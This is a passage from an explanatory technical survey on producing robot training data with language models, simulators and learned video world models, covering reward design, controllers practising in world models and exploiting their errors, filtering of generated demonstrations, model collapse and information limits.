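The target speed was 2 metres per second. Most of the improvement over Eureka came from the reward, since the robot already walked at 1.21 metres per second without randomization. The tested ranges were also essential, because when GPT-4 chose settings without them, 15 of the 16 controllers moved so violently that the researchers counted them as failures. GPT-4 could evidently identify friction as important for walking, but finding how much variation this controller could tolerate required the simulator.

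In a second test, a robot hand had 20 seconds to rotate a cube. The best DrEureka controller managed about one and a half turns, against half a turn for the human design. The paper describes this as "nearly 300% more", but it is 2.9 times as much, or 190% more. The 16 DrEureka controllers averaged about three-quarters of a turn and dropped the cube after 16 seconds on average, while the human design held it for the full 20.

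Someone still had to test all 16 controllers on the real robot to find the best one, because each had trained under different conditions and their simulated scores were not comparable. Ma and colleagues list this as a limitation. The choice of controller mattered a great deal for the cube but little for walking, where an average controller was good enough.

The researchers also trained the dog to balance on a yoga ball, a task for which nobody had yet designed a reward. It stayed on for an average of 15 seconds in the laboratory, loosely strapped to a person who could support it, and for more than four minutes outdoors. The simulator could not model the soft, bouncy ball accurately, but randomization partly made up for this.

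### Newer models in the same loop

Researchers still use Eureka as a baseline, but they have changed the feedback given to the language model. *RDA* (2026) compares its method with Eureka, running both on GPT-5 with the same training budget. In that version of Eureka, the language model receives only the average, minimum and maximum of each part of the reward. RDA also has a vision-language model watch the robot's movements, identify why an attempt failed and check which steps of the task the robot completed. A success rate alone can hide these details. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites recent work in which controllers trained with only success-rate feedback reached the goal while ignoring the instruction.

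Language models can also revise the training world or the controller instead of the reward. *Weights or Skills* (2026) describes Eurekaverse, in which a language model writes a series of increasingly difficult obstacle courses, and the parkour skills learned there transfer to a real robot. Eurekaverse connects world building to training results, which SceneSmith does not do. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), the language model rewrites the controller's code after every attempt. Each revision takes a single trial instead of a full training run, but the method's developers expect weaker results on tasks that benefit from long practice.

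The 2023 results are weak evidence of what current models can do, and newer experiments are hard to compare with them. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) runs a Eureka-style loop with GPT-6 Astra in Isaac Lab, but with four training runs (two rounds of two reward functions each), compared with 400 in the original. The simulator and tasks also differ, so comparing the scores would not show whether GPT-6 Astra writes better rewards than GPT-4 did.

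In the same experiment, the agent also writes the scoring function, whereas Eureka used scoring functions that people had written for existing benchmarks without the language model's rewards in mind. The agent first builds the task and its evaluator, then searches for rewards that do well on that evaluator. If the agent has misunderstood the task, both the reward and the evaluator can contain the same mistake, and a high score will not reveal it.

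## Can a controller practise inside a learned world model?

In DreamGen, the video model determines what the robot does, and the controller imitates the finished footage. A controller can also practise inside a video world model, choosing its own actions while the model predicts what the cameras would show next. The controller can then learn by trial and error without anyone building a simulated scene. But it also learns from the model's wrong predictions, and reinforcement learning steers it towards the ones that raise its reward.

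### How the loop works

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes passive prediction, where a model continues a video without being given actions, from prediction that depends on actions. In a closed loop, the next actions also depend on the images the model has just generated.

*Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes such a loop for a robot arm with three cameras. The loop starts with a written instruction and a real image o_t, the only real image the controller receives. The controller returns a block of actions A_t, covering up to one second. The world model W then generates the images that should follow, o_{t+1}, …, o_{t+H} ∼ W(o_t, A_t), where H is the number of steps in the block. The controller receives the last of these images and chooses the next block.

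A physics simulator applies its equations to a list of every object's position and speed, so a mug hidden behind the gripper is still in the list. A video world model has only the recent images and actions, so it has to infer everything else, including where the hidden mug is.

Ctrl-World reduces guesswork by generating all three camera views together. A single outside camera may not show whether the gripper's fingers have closed on anything, so a model with only one view may show an object snapping into the gripper without contact. Ctrl-World also keeps seven earlier frames, one or two seconds apart, each labelled with the arm's position. When the arm returns to a position, the model can reuse what the camera showed there before.

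### How errors build up

A learned world model uses each image it generates as the input for its next prediction. Suppose each one-second prediction has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. A whole rollout then has an 82% chance of being right after ten seconds, 67% after twenty and 30% after a minute. Real models may do worse, because an image that already contains an error looks less like the training data, which makes another error more likely.

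*DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training the model on its own output. It uses a slow, accurate version of the model to train a faster one. At first the fast version continues sequences from the slow one. Later it continues its own sequences, errors included, for up to 49 frames, and training corrects the last 13. *LucidSim* used DAgger for much the same reason. DreamDojo's fast version runs about four times as quickly as the slow one, although its minute-long videos match the real footage slightly less closely.

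Gao and colleagues point out that robot datasets consist mostly of expert demonstrations, so a world model may also respond poorly to actions that no expert would take. If nearly every recorded attempt to pick up a cup succeeds, the model may show the cup rising even when the gripper misses. DreamDojo is trained on human video, nearly all of it crowdsourced, which covers a wider range of behaviour. Twelve volunteers compared the larger DreamDojo model's videos of unfamiliar scenes with those of a model without this training, and preferred DreamDojo's physics 73.5% of the time.

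DreamDojo still simulates slapping and fast waving poorly, and robots succeed more often in its videos than in reality. Ctrl-World instead underestimates success. One controller closed a laptop in 70% of real attempts but only 5% of attempts inside the model.

### Why training finds the mistakes

A controller's score in the model is Ĵ(π) = J(π) + e(π), where J(π) is its score in reality and e(π) is the model's error for that controller. Training maximises Ĵ, which a large positive error can raise as effectively as real skill. Suppose one controller succeeds in 60% of attempts both in reality and in the model. Training will favour a second controller that succeeds in only 20% of real attempts but 90% of attempts in the model, where it can lift objects without touching them.

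*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks one controller strictly above another when the true order is the opposite. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible controllers is large.

*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) shows this happening with a Unitree G1 humanoid. In one generated rollout, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it, as if pulled by an "invisible force".

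Physics simulators also have errors that a controller can exploit, such as a gripper sinking into a drawer, but a developer can trace these to an equation or a setting and correct them. A video model has no single line of code to correct, so developers usually add more data or train it further.

### A video game inside a neural network

In the best-known early example, *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a controller inside a learned copy of a video game. In the game, a version of Doom, the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 runs is more than 750.

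Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 runs of random play. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to use the player's action and the frames so far to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player was about to die. These two networks then replaced the game for training the controller. The controller had only 1,088 parameters, which an evolutionary algorithm adjusted to increase survival time.

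In early experiments, the controller learned tricks that do not work in the actual game. In some runs it moved so that the monsters never fired, and in others its movements made half-formed fireballs disappear.

The remedy was to make the learned game less predictable. The second network predicts a mixture of possible next frames, such as one in which a monster fires and one in which it doesn't, and the program picks one at random. Raising a setting called the temperature, τ, makes the program pick unlikely outcomes more often. At a very low temperature, it nearly always picks the most likely one. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures, then tested all five controllers in the actual game.

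| Temperature τ | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores about 210 in the actual game, so the controller trained at the lowest temperature was nearly perfect in the learned game but no better than random in the real one. At that temperature, the program never sampled the less likely outcome in which a fireball forms. The monsters therefore never fired, whatever the player did, and the controller did not learn to dodge.

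Raising the temperature brought the fireballs back. It also made tricks less reliable, since a movement that removes a fireball under one exact prediction may fail when the prediction varies. This noise works much like domain randomization. At a temperature of 1.15, the learned game was harder than the actual one, and the controller did better in the actual game than in training. At 1.30, the learned game was too hard to learn much from, although the resulting controller played more consistently.

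The two controllers that failed in the actual game had the highest scores in the learned game, and only tests in the actual game showed that 1.15 was the best setting. Such tests are quick and harmless in a video game, but each one on a robot takes time and can cause damage.

Ha and Schmidhuber also gave the controller access to the second network's internal state, which made it easier to exploit the model's errors. Controllers in today's video models usually receive only images, as a real robot would, but the humanoid's teleporting box shows that they can still exploit such errors.

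### Practice followed by imitation

Guo and colleagues used Ctrl-World to improve π0.5, the same pretrained controller that RoboRender used, on instructions and objects it handled badly. They generated 400 rollouts per task, varying the wording of the instruction or the arm's starting position. People then picked 25 to 50 successful ones, and the controller learned to imitate these rollouts.

| Type of task | Before | After |
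|---|---|---|
| Pick the object in a named position, such as top right | 29% | 88% |
| Pick the larger or smaller object | 44% | 91% |
| Fold a towel in a named direction | 58% | 80% |
| Handle a glove or a stapler | 25% | 75% |
| Average | 38.7% | 83.4% |

The controller imitates selected successes rather than learning by reinforcement, so it does not directly search for actions that score well in the model. The human judges could also reject a rollout in which an object jumped into the gripper. Most of the tasks test whether the robot understands which object or direction an instruction refers to, and the controller could already grasp and fold. Guo and colleagues do not expect the model to be accurate enough to improve a robot's physical skill on instructions it already knows.

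DreamDojo has been used less for training so far. Gao and colleagues used it to choose between actions while a robot was packing fruit. Five versions of a controller each proposed a movement, DreamDojo predicted the result of each, and a separate model picked the most promising one. This nearly doubled the success rate compared with choosing among the proposals at random, but it did not change the controllers.

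### Reinforcement learning, tested on a real robot

*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a controller by reinforcement learning inside a video model and then tested it on a real arm. The video model, WorldGym, had learned from recordings of real robots. Each practice run started from a single image and an instruction and lasted up to 40 steps. GPT-4o then assessed the generated video and gave a reward of 1 if the robot had completed the task and 0 otherwise.

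The controller makes eight attempts at each task. Each attempt receives an advantage A = (r − μ)/σ, where r is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two attempts succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.46, so the successes get about +1.6 and the failures about −0.5. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the rewards are identical and the program discards the group.

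Sharma and colleagues compared the resulting controller with three others. The first only imitated human demonstrations. The second also imitated successful rollouts from the world model, as in Ctrl-World, but a vision-language model selected the rollouts. The third practised in SIMPLER, a conventional simulator built to resemble this robot and its tasks. They ran the real-robot tests in five batches of ten attempts per task.

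| Task | Demonstrations only | Plus selected rollouts | Practice in simulator | Practice in world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 30% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| Aubergine into blue sink | 4% | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Aubergine into yellow basket | 8% | 17% | 40% | 78% |
| Average | 28.5% | 29.3% | 45% | 67.5% |

The improvement of up to 18 times over imitation claimed in the abstract comes from the blue sink, where the controller trained by imitation had succeeded only about twice in 50 attempts. The gains on the two aubergine tasks are still far too large to be due to chance, and they show that a controller can learn something useful in a world model that makes mistakes.

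Imitating selected rollouts barely helped here, although it more than doubled the success rate in Ctrl-World. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the controller may have copied hallucinated successes that the vision-language model failed to reject. In Ctrl-World, people selected the rollouts, but the controller, video model and tasks also differed, so human selection may not explain the better result.

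The comparison with SIMPLER also doesn't establish what caused the gap. The simulator had one advantage because its training scenes included digital twins of the test setups, while the world model's did not. But the two controllers trained with different rewards. In SIMPLER, the robot completed most tasks so rarely that a pass-or-fail reward gave it nothing to learn from, so the researchers gave partial credit instead. The world model also learned to generate images from real video, while nobody had repainted the simulator's images to look more realistic. Some of the gap may therefore come from realistic appearance rather than better physics. Sharma and colleagues say it is unclear whether video models have more realistic physics than simulators.

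Versions of the controller trained with extra objects in the starting pictures, new instructions or more tasks scored 78% to 81%, against 74% for the original. However, these tests took place inside WorldGym, where the controllers had trained. Ha and Schmidhuber's failed controllers also did best in the learned game.

### Generated games and half-generated roads

Game agents can practise in the same kind of loop. Google DeepMind has placed SIMA 2, an agent that follows instructions in video games, inside worlds generated by its Genie 3 model. SIMA 2 chooses a move, Genie 3 generates the next view, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to design the levels, so the supply of new ones is practically unlimited.

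Moving around a generated world is easier to simulate than handling the objects in it. Gao and colleagues observe that video world models have advanced mainly with discrete controls, such as a game's "turn left", and much less with the many continuous joint movements of a robot in contact with things. An agent can still walk past a wall whose texture changes slightly, but a mug handle that shifts by a centimetre can ruin a grasp.

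One compromise, used in driving, is to generate only the sensor images with a learned model and leave the traffic and physics to conventional software. OmniDreams generates images in this way inside the driving simulator AlpaSim. If it draws a lorry badly, the lorry still has a definite position in the simulator, and driving into it still counts as a collision. The controller therefore cannot earn a reward by making the lorry vanish from the image, although it may learn to brake at the wrong time if the image doesn't match the simulator. LucidSim also combines generated images with conventionally simulated physics.

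This arrangement suits driving because a car is supposed to avoid contact, and equations describe the motion of rigid vehicles fairly well. It would help less with folding laundry, where the robot has to touch the cloth.

### Defences against exploitation

The simplest defence is to keep rollouts short so that errors have less time to build up. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a safe horizon, a rollout length within which a controller cannot exploit the model, but only under a relaxed definition of exploitation. But a short rollout may end before the robot has finished the task, leaving nothing to reward. Starting some rollouts partway through a recorded task, for example with the gripper already at the drawer handle, partly avoids this. *WoVR* (2026), which shows a grasp that succeeded in the model and failed on the robot, also reduces the number of predictions that build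 on one another.

Another approach lets the rollout continue but reduces the reward where the model is unreliable. The adjusted reward is r′ = r − λu, where u estimates the model's uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. One way to estimate u is to train several models with different random starting values, called an ensemble, and measure how much their predictions differ. The predictions tend to be similar where training data were plentiful. But if none of the recordings shows a failed grasp, all the models may predict that every grasp succeeds, which makes u low. Running several large video models also multiplies the computation required. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead produces a hallucination score for the generated rollouts and reduces the influence of badly hallucinated stretches on training. With any such penalty, a high λ keeps the controller close to behaviour already in the recordings,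 so it learns little new.

Adding noise, as Ha and Schmidhuber did, doesn't require estimating uncertainty. *PlayWorld* (2026) suggests that random variation between generated videos may help robots too, by exposing the controller to many plausible outcomes. But in the same experiments, several controllers trained in competing world models partly collapsed into nonsensical actions that earned a high reward only in the model, so random variation was evidently not enough to prevent this.

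Updating the model with real data can remove errors that short rollouts, penalties and noise leave in place. The humanoid's developers ran the controller that had exploited the model's errors on the real robot, where the box stayed put, and added those recordings to the world model's training data. The generated box then stopped teleporting. A controller's exploits show which data the model lacks, so a few targeted recordings may help more than many ordinary demonstrations.

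Updating the world model once may not be enough, because the controller keeps changing. *WoVR+* (2026) warns that, with continued practice, the controller's actions can drift away from those in the model's training data. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) therefore alternates between training the controller and updating the model with rollouts from the improved controller. After two rounds, real-world success rose by 36.7% on one task and 26.6% on another, which reflects both the extra practice and the better model.

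Sharma and colleagues refreshed their model with about 100 real recordings for each of the four test tasks, and success at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 95%. But practising in the original model from a picture of the test scene, without any new recordings, had raised it to 100%, though performance on other tasks got worse. The drawer result is therefore poor evidence for refreshing. Refreshing also took about 400 runs on a real robot, which is the kind of work that practising in a world model was meant to save.

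## How are faulty samples kept out of the training data?

A pipeline that generates thousands of demonstrations also generates bad ones, and a controller that learns by imitation copies them. Developers therefore check the demonstrations before training the controller on them. These checks have to deal with at least four kinds of fault.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Objects vanish or merge | A mug passes behind the gripper and never reappears, or fuses with the plate under it. |
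| The commands do not match the video | The video shows a hand reaching left for a can, but the inferred commands move it forward. |
| The task only looks complete | The generated gripper lifts a block with a grasp that fails on the real robot. |
| Near-duplicates | Hundreds of videos show the same mug lifted from the same side. |

A near-duplicate may be flawless, so a developer can find it only by comparing samples with each other. *RoboCurate* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) cut a collection of 30,000 real recordings to 3,000 by removing episodes with repeated instructions. This rule is crude because a robot can carry out the same instruction in different ways.

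### The simulator's own success test

In a physics simulator, a few lines of code can check whether a drawer is open or a mug is on a plate. Data selected from simulated runs can be very good. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) reports that curated runs of its own robot system were as effective for training a controller as the same amount of expert demonstrations.

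A success test, like Eureka's score, can still pass a run that depends on wrong physics. It also needs a simulated scene, which a generated video lacks. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that DreamGen does not validate its individual demonstrations.

### Replaying the inferred commands

RoboCurate adds a simulator to a pipeline like DreamGen's. It runs the inferred commands on a simulated copy of the robot and records a video of the result. If the commands are right, the arm should move the same way in this video as in the generated one.

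A small neural network compares 16 frames from each of the two videos. Kim and colleagues trained it on real recordings, whose commands are known, so nobody had to label examples by hand. For matching pairs, they used a real video and the replay of its own commands. For mismatches, they used a replay from a different moment, or from another recording of the same kind of task, so that the network had to learn differences in movement instead of recognising the task. Before the comparison, a vision-language model scores how plausible the hand's path looks, and RoboCurate drops videos that score below 3 out of 5.

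The researchers checked 400 generated samples by hand and found 27 in which the video was accurate but the commands were wrong. RoboCurate discarded 19 of them (70.4%). The vision-language judge from DreamGen Bench discarded one, because it evaluates only the video, and the videos were accurate. The test is small, and the researchers do not report how many good samples each filter discarded in it.

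They also trained controllers on real recordings, with and without 10,000 generated videos, then fine-tuned them on simulated demonstrations and tested them on 24 simulated tabletop tasks.

| Data used before fine-tuning | 300 demonstrations per task | 1,000 demonstrations per task |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings only | 15.4% | 27.9% |
| Plus generated videos, as in DreamGen | 19.5% | 32.1% |
| Plus generated videos with more varied scenes | 22.7% | 34.0% |
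| The same videos, filtered | 29.3% | 34.6% |

The abstract reports a 90.3% improvement from the first row to the last, a gain of 13.9 percentage points. Filtering accounts for 6.6 of those points, and the generated videos and varied scenes account for the rest. With 1,000 demonstrations per task, filtering added only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

The faulty samples also stayed in the training data for most of this experiment. Kim and colleagues used all the generated videos for the first 50,000 training steps and only the filtered ones for the last 10,000, because they hypothesized that quality matters more late in training. The comparison therefore shows the value of finishing on cleaner data, and excluding the faulty samples from the start might give a different result.

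For tests on two real humanoids, the researchers used the comparison network to pick the best of four candidates for each generated demonstration. The average score rose from 27.8% to 38.9% on one robot, where attempts could earn partial credit, and from 26.6% to 31.3% on the other, a difference of three attempts out of 64.

RoboCurate's simulated scene contains no objects, so the replay checks only the robot's movement. If a mug in the generated video rises while the gripper closes beside it, the arm movements in the video and the simulation still match, and the sample can pass. Replaying the commands in a rebuilt scene, as Grounded-Dreamer does, can catch this error, but it requires reconstructing every object first.

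### A vision-language model as judge

A vision-language model can check the objects as well as the arm. *Ego2Robot* (2026), which turns videos of people into robot data, uses one as the last of several checks. Simpler programs first reject frames in which the simulated robot collides with itself or misses its intended position by 5 centimetres or more. They then flag extreme values and sudden jumps in the motion. Finally, the vision-language model, Qwen3.5, compares four frames from each second of video with the task description and flags a wrong action, object or target, or a failed attempt.

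Judges of this kind barely improved results in Kim and colleagues' tests. Filtering with the DreamGen Bench judge raised average success from 22.7% to 22.8%, and filtering with a model trained specifically to judge physics raised it to 23.0%. With RoboCurate's own judge, which is limited to a narrower question about the path of the robot's hand, average success reached 24.2% without the replay. A judge may also accept the generator's mistakes, as Sharma and colleagues suspected theirs did.

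Developers can combine these methods. *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a robot model whose developers used both a Gemini judge and a motion comparison to check its generated training videos. People can also check the videos themselves. For *Mem-World* (2026), people chose 20 to 30 successful videos from 200 for each task. Training on the chosen videos raised average real-world success on three long tasks from 58% to 72%.

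### How much of what passes is good?

Suppose 300 of 1,000 generated samples are good, and a check passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 270 good and 70 bad samples get through, so 79% of what passes is good. Now suppose half of the bad samples have a fault the check never catches. All 350 get through, along with 35 of the other bad ones, so only 41% of what passes is good.

A second check helps only if it catches faulty samples that the first one misses. The table assumes that the second check also passes 90% of good samples and that the two checks' errors are otherwise independent.

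| Checks | Good samples that pass | Bad samples that pass | Good share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| One check without a blind spot | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| One check that misses half of the bad samples | 270 | 385 | 41% |
| The same, plus a second check with the same blind spot | 243 | about 354 | 41% |
| The same, plus a second check that catches 90% of the missed samples and no others | 243 | 70 | 78% |

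A check should make different errors from the generator. A video model trained mainly on successful grasps tends to show success, and a judge shown a few frames of a raised mug may accept the grasp as successful. A physics simulator is less likely to show a false success, because it will not normally lift a mug that nothing is touching.

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) derives how high a generator's error rate can be before checking its output stops working. In the paper's theory, a generator labels examples as one of two classes and gets a share p of them wrong. A check passes a share φ of the correct labels and ψ of the wrong ones. With unlimited data, a model trained on what passes becomes perfectly accurate if p is below p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ), and gets every label wrong if p is above it. In the example above, p is 0.7. The check without a blind spot is good enough,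 because its p* is 0.9. The blind spot raises ψ to 0.55, which lowers p* to 0.62, so the check is no longer good enough.

At the threshold, good samples stop being the majority of those that pass. With two classes, every wrong label supports the same wrong answer. But robot demonstrations can fail in many ways, so there is no reason to expect such a sudden switch when exactly half of the samples that pass are good.

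### Training on a model's own output

Faults can build up when developers train each new generator on the previous one's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the resulting decline model collapse. The models first lose rare cases, and later their output becomes much less varied and bears little resemblance to the original data.

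Chance alone can start this process. Suppose one demonstration in 1,000 shows a robot regrasping a cup that slips. Even if a generator reproduces that rate exactly, a new set of 1,000 samples has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of containing no regrasp. A model trained only on that set has no example of regrasping to learn from, and neither do later models trained only on its output.

Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on text generated by the previous version. The model got worse at predicting real text. The decline was slight when each round kept a random 10% of the original data, though those runs also trained for twice as many passes. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) confirms that models collapse when generated data replaces the real data. When it accumulated alongside the original data instead, the models did not collapse, whatever their size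 or design.

Researchers still disagree about how dangerous it is to train on generated data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that a model can stop improving when as little as 0.1% of its training data is generated. In response to the wider alarm, *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) weighs such results by how plausible their assumptions are.

An outside verifier can also filter the generated data. Feng and colleagues trained a model on 200,000 examples to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. A new model trained on 10 million of its unchecked answers did worse than the original. When a program kept only the answers within 1% of the correct ones, accuracy nearly doubled. The original model could not have made this selection itself. When it proposed 50 answers to a problem, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but its top choice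 was right only 19.2% of the time.

Even an independent verifier has to be good at ranking the particular generator's output, which is a different skill from producing good output. In the same paper, Llama-3 wrote better news summaries than Llama-2, but using it to select Llama-2's summaries worked about as well as selecting at random. Llama-2's own selection did better, perhaps because it favoured summaries that were easy to learn from.

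A verifier's errors also matter more with each round. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this in linear regression, where a model estimates a list of numbers θ. If θ_k is the model's estimate after k rounds and θ_c is the verifier's estimate, the average of ‖θ_k − θ_c‖² is at most ρ^(2k) times its starting value, plus sampling noise, with ρ below 1. The model therefore moves towards θ_c, which may differ from the true θ. Early rounds can still help because filtering removes random error, but the gains later stop or reverse unless the verifier is unbiased.

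Yi and colleagues saw a similar pattern with handwritten digits. Their generator started from 500 real images, and a verifier trained on 60,000 filtered its output for 40 rounds. The generator reached a Fréchet inception distance of 21.17 (lower is better), close to the 17.56 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000 images. Much of this improvement presumably came from the real images used to train the verifier. When the verifier was trained on fewer images, the generator stopped improving early or began to get worse.

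### The nearest tests on robots

These results all come from mathematical models, language models and image generators. A direct test for robotics would repeatedly retrain a video generator on its own footage and measure how well the resulting controllers work. *Self-Improving Loops for Visual Robotic Planning* (Luo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this test. Its video model generates a plan, an inverse dynamics model converts the plan into commands, and a robot carries them out. The video model then trains on recordings of these runs.

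Over four rounds of retraining on 12 simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 14.7% to 44.2% when the simulator's success test selected the runs for retraining, and from 17.0% to 38.4% when a vision-language model did. Without a filter, it improved little. On a real arm, the success rate rose even without filtering, as long as the researchers combined their model with one trained on internet video.

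This loop differs from the one that causes collapse because its recordings show what happened when the robot moved. Even a failed run shows how real objects behave, which a generated video may not. The gains still levelled off after about five rounds. Luo and colleagues suggest this was because the robot kept collecting similar experiences, and a success test cannot detect such near-duplicates.

*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) retrained a controller for 20 rounds, each time on its own successful runs and the expert demonstrations. Success rose at first and then levelled off. These experiments suggest that retraining on filtered output can continue for some time without obvious collapse, but they do not show whether this holds for generated video of actions that no robot or simulator has carried out.

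### What filtering throws away

Every filter also rejects some good samples. Kim and colleagues tested their comparison network on 400 matching and 100 mismatched pairs of videos. Their published precision figures imply the following trade-off.

| Matching pairs kept, out of 400 | Mismatched pairs that also pass, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 5 |
| 200 | about 17 |
| 300 | about 42 |
| 400 | about 75 |

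The filter has to discard half of the good pairs to reject five-sixths of the mismatches. A developer who can easily generate more videos may accept this loss. In the training tests, success rose from 25.2% to 29.3% as the researchers made the filter stricter. They did not test anything stricter than their standard setting, so it is unknown when the lost samples would start to outweigh the benefit.

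The greater danger is that the check rejects some kinds of good samples more often than others. Suppose that 2% of the good samples show a robot recovering from a slip, and that the check passes only 20% of these because they look unusual. It can still pass 90% of good samples overall, but the share of recoveries falls from 2% to about 0.4%. Losing them could be serious, since LucidSim's student depended heavily on learning to correct its own mistakes. Ego2Robot's limits on sudden movements carry a similar risk because they are based on the dataset's statistics. If most of the data shows slow movements, a valid hammer blow may look like an error.

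Yi and colleagues kept the top 10% of images for each digit, because the easiest digits would otherwise have dominated the training data. Their verifier still disproportionately rejected the kinds of image that were harder to generate. A robot developer could set a similar quota for each task, but a quota does not help with a task the system never completes, because there are no successful attempts to keep. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs some initial success.

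Developers can also keep rejected samples for other uses. A real recording of a failed grasp is a poor demonstration for a controller to imitate, but it is useful for training a world model.

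## Why can the whole do better than its parts, and how is that shown?

Filtering removes faulty samples, but the good ones still contain only what the models that generated them had learned. A pipeline can outperform each of its parts because the parts learned from different evidence. To show that it does, researchers have to separate the effect of combining the parts from those of extra data, extra computing and a controller that was already good.

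### Where the extra information comes from

Let X be the facts about the world that matter for a task, D the data a model trained on, and Z anything computed from D, such as generated videos or a controller trained on them. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much Z reduces uncertainty about X. If Z depends on X only through D, the data-processing inequality applies:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D)

Processing data cannot add information about the world that the data did not contain. Suppose a drawer's rails are equally likely to be smooth or sticky, so their condition is one bit of information. If the training photographs contain no clue to it, neither will a million videos generated from them. Li, Sun and Deng (2026) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* that randomness in the generator does not help, because random numbers contain no information about the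 rails.

*Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) similarly proves that a synthetic sample cannot give a more precise estimate of an unknown quantity than the data it was generated from. If a developer measured friction in 20 real pulls and generated 20,000 synthetic pulls from them, the usual formula would give a margin of error about 32 times smaller, but the estimate would be no more accurate.

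The limit rises when a second source of evidence, S, enters the process. Li and colleagues write the new limit as

I(X;D,S) = I(X;D) + I(X;S|D)

where the last term is what S adds to D. They are mainly concerned with language models, for which S might be a program that checks answers. The equation also holds if D is the evidence behind a physics simulator and S is the photographs behind an image generator.

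| Part | Evidence behind it | What it contributes for a drawer | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics simulator | Laws of mechanics, measurements of the robot | How the handle moves after a given motor command | The look of real handles and kitchens |
| Image generator | Photographs with captions | The look of oak, brass and morning light | Forces and motor commands |
| Language model | Text | Which rooms have drawers, and what people keep in them | Exact shapes and positions |

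Generative models, simulators and learned controllers cover more together than any one of them does alone. But none of them contains information about the friction in a particular drawer's rails, so combining them cannot provide it.

The inequality limits what a controller could learn, but computation is still useful. The simulator's equations already determine which movements open a simulated drawer, yet a teacher controller needs many attempts to find one. Practice teaches the controller this skill without adding any facts about the world beyond those in the equations.

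### Joined knowledge, selection and practice

When a generator repaints a simulated drawer and leaves the handle in place, the resulting sample combines what the generator has learned about appearance with the simulator's motor commands. A pipeline can also improve through selection, which Li and colleagues describe as exploring and then selecting. Random variation produces many candidates, and an outside check, which is the second source of information, keeps those that suit the task. In *JoyAI-Sim* (2026), a controller trained only on real demonstrations succeeded in 60% of attempts on a real robot. Adding demonstrations made in simulation raised this to 90%, and success was highest when people had filtered them.

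Selection stops adding information if the check drifts along with the model. Li and colleagues repeatedly retrained a language-model judge on its own verdicts, with no outside standard. The judge became stricter every round and eventually rejected nearly everything, although the answers had not changed.

More varied practice can help even without a new source of evidence. A thousand recoloured copies of one drawer contain no new facts about how drawers move, but they stop the controller from relying on colour. The developer has supplied the fact that colour does not affect the movement. RoboRender's gain from a second video per simulated run came from more varied practice, as did much of LucidSim's gain from letting the student practise, since the teacher and the image generator stayed the same.

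### How errors multiply

Each added part can also introduce errors. Suppose a sample passes through five stages, each right 95% of the time, and a mistake at any stage spoils it. If the mistakes are independent, about 77% of the samples (0.95⁵) are sound. To keep 95% sound, each stage would have to be right about 99% of the time.

Mistakes are often not independent. A glass-fronted drawer, for example, may confuse the depth estimator, the masking program and the image generator. If each of the five stages is right 95% of the time inside the pipeline, between 75% and 95% of samples will be sound. The lower figure applies if no two mistakes fall on the same sample, and the higher if all five stages fail on the same samples.

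That condition can fail because developers often measure each part on clean inputs. A masking program that is right on 95% of real photographs may do worse on generated ones. If each of the last four stages were right only 85% of the time on the previous stage's output, about half the samples would be sound.

Later parts can also hide an earlier error or make it worse. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied an image-captioning system in which one part listed words for what was in a picture, a second wrote captions from those words, and a third ranked the captions. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the list wrongly included a computer. Correcting the list made the final caption worse, because the second part rated a teddy bear with glasses as unlikely and wrote about a person instead.

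A training set with 23% bad samples may still produce a good controller, depending on the kind of error. Li and colleagues note that random errors tend to cancel out during training, while systematic ones accumulate. If the generator draws the handle sometimes too far left and sometimes too far right, the controller may still learn to reach for the middle. If it always draws it two centimetres too far left, more data will only reinforce the mistake.

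### A two-by-two test

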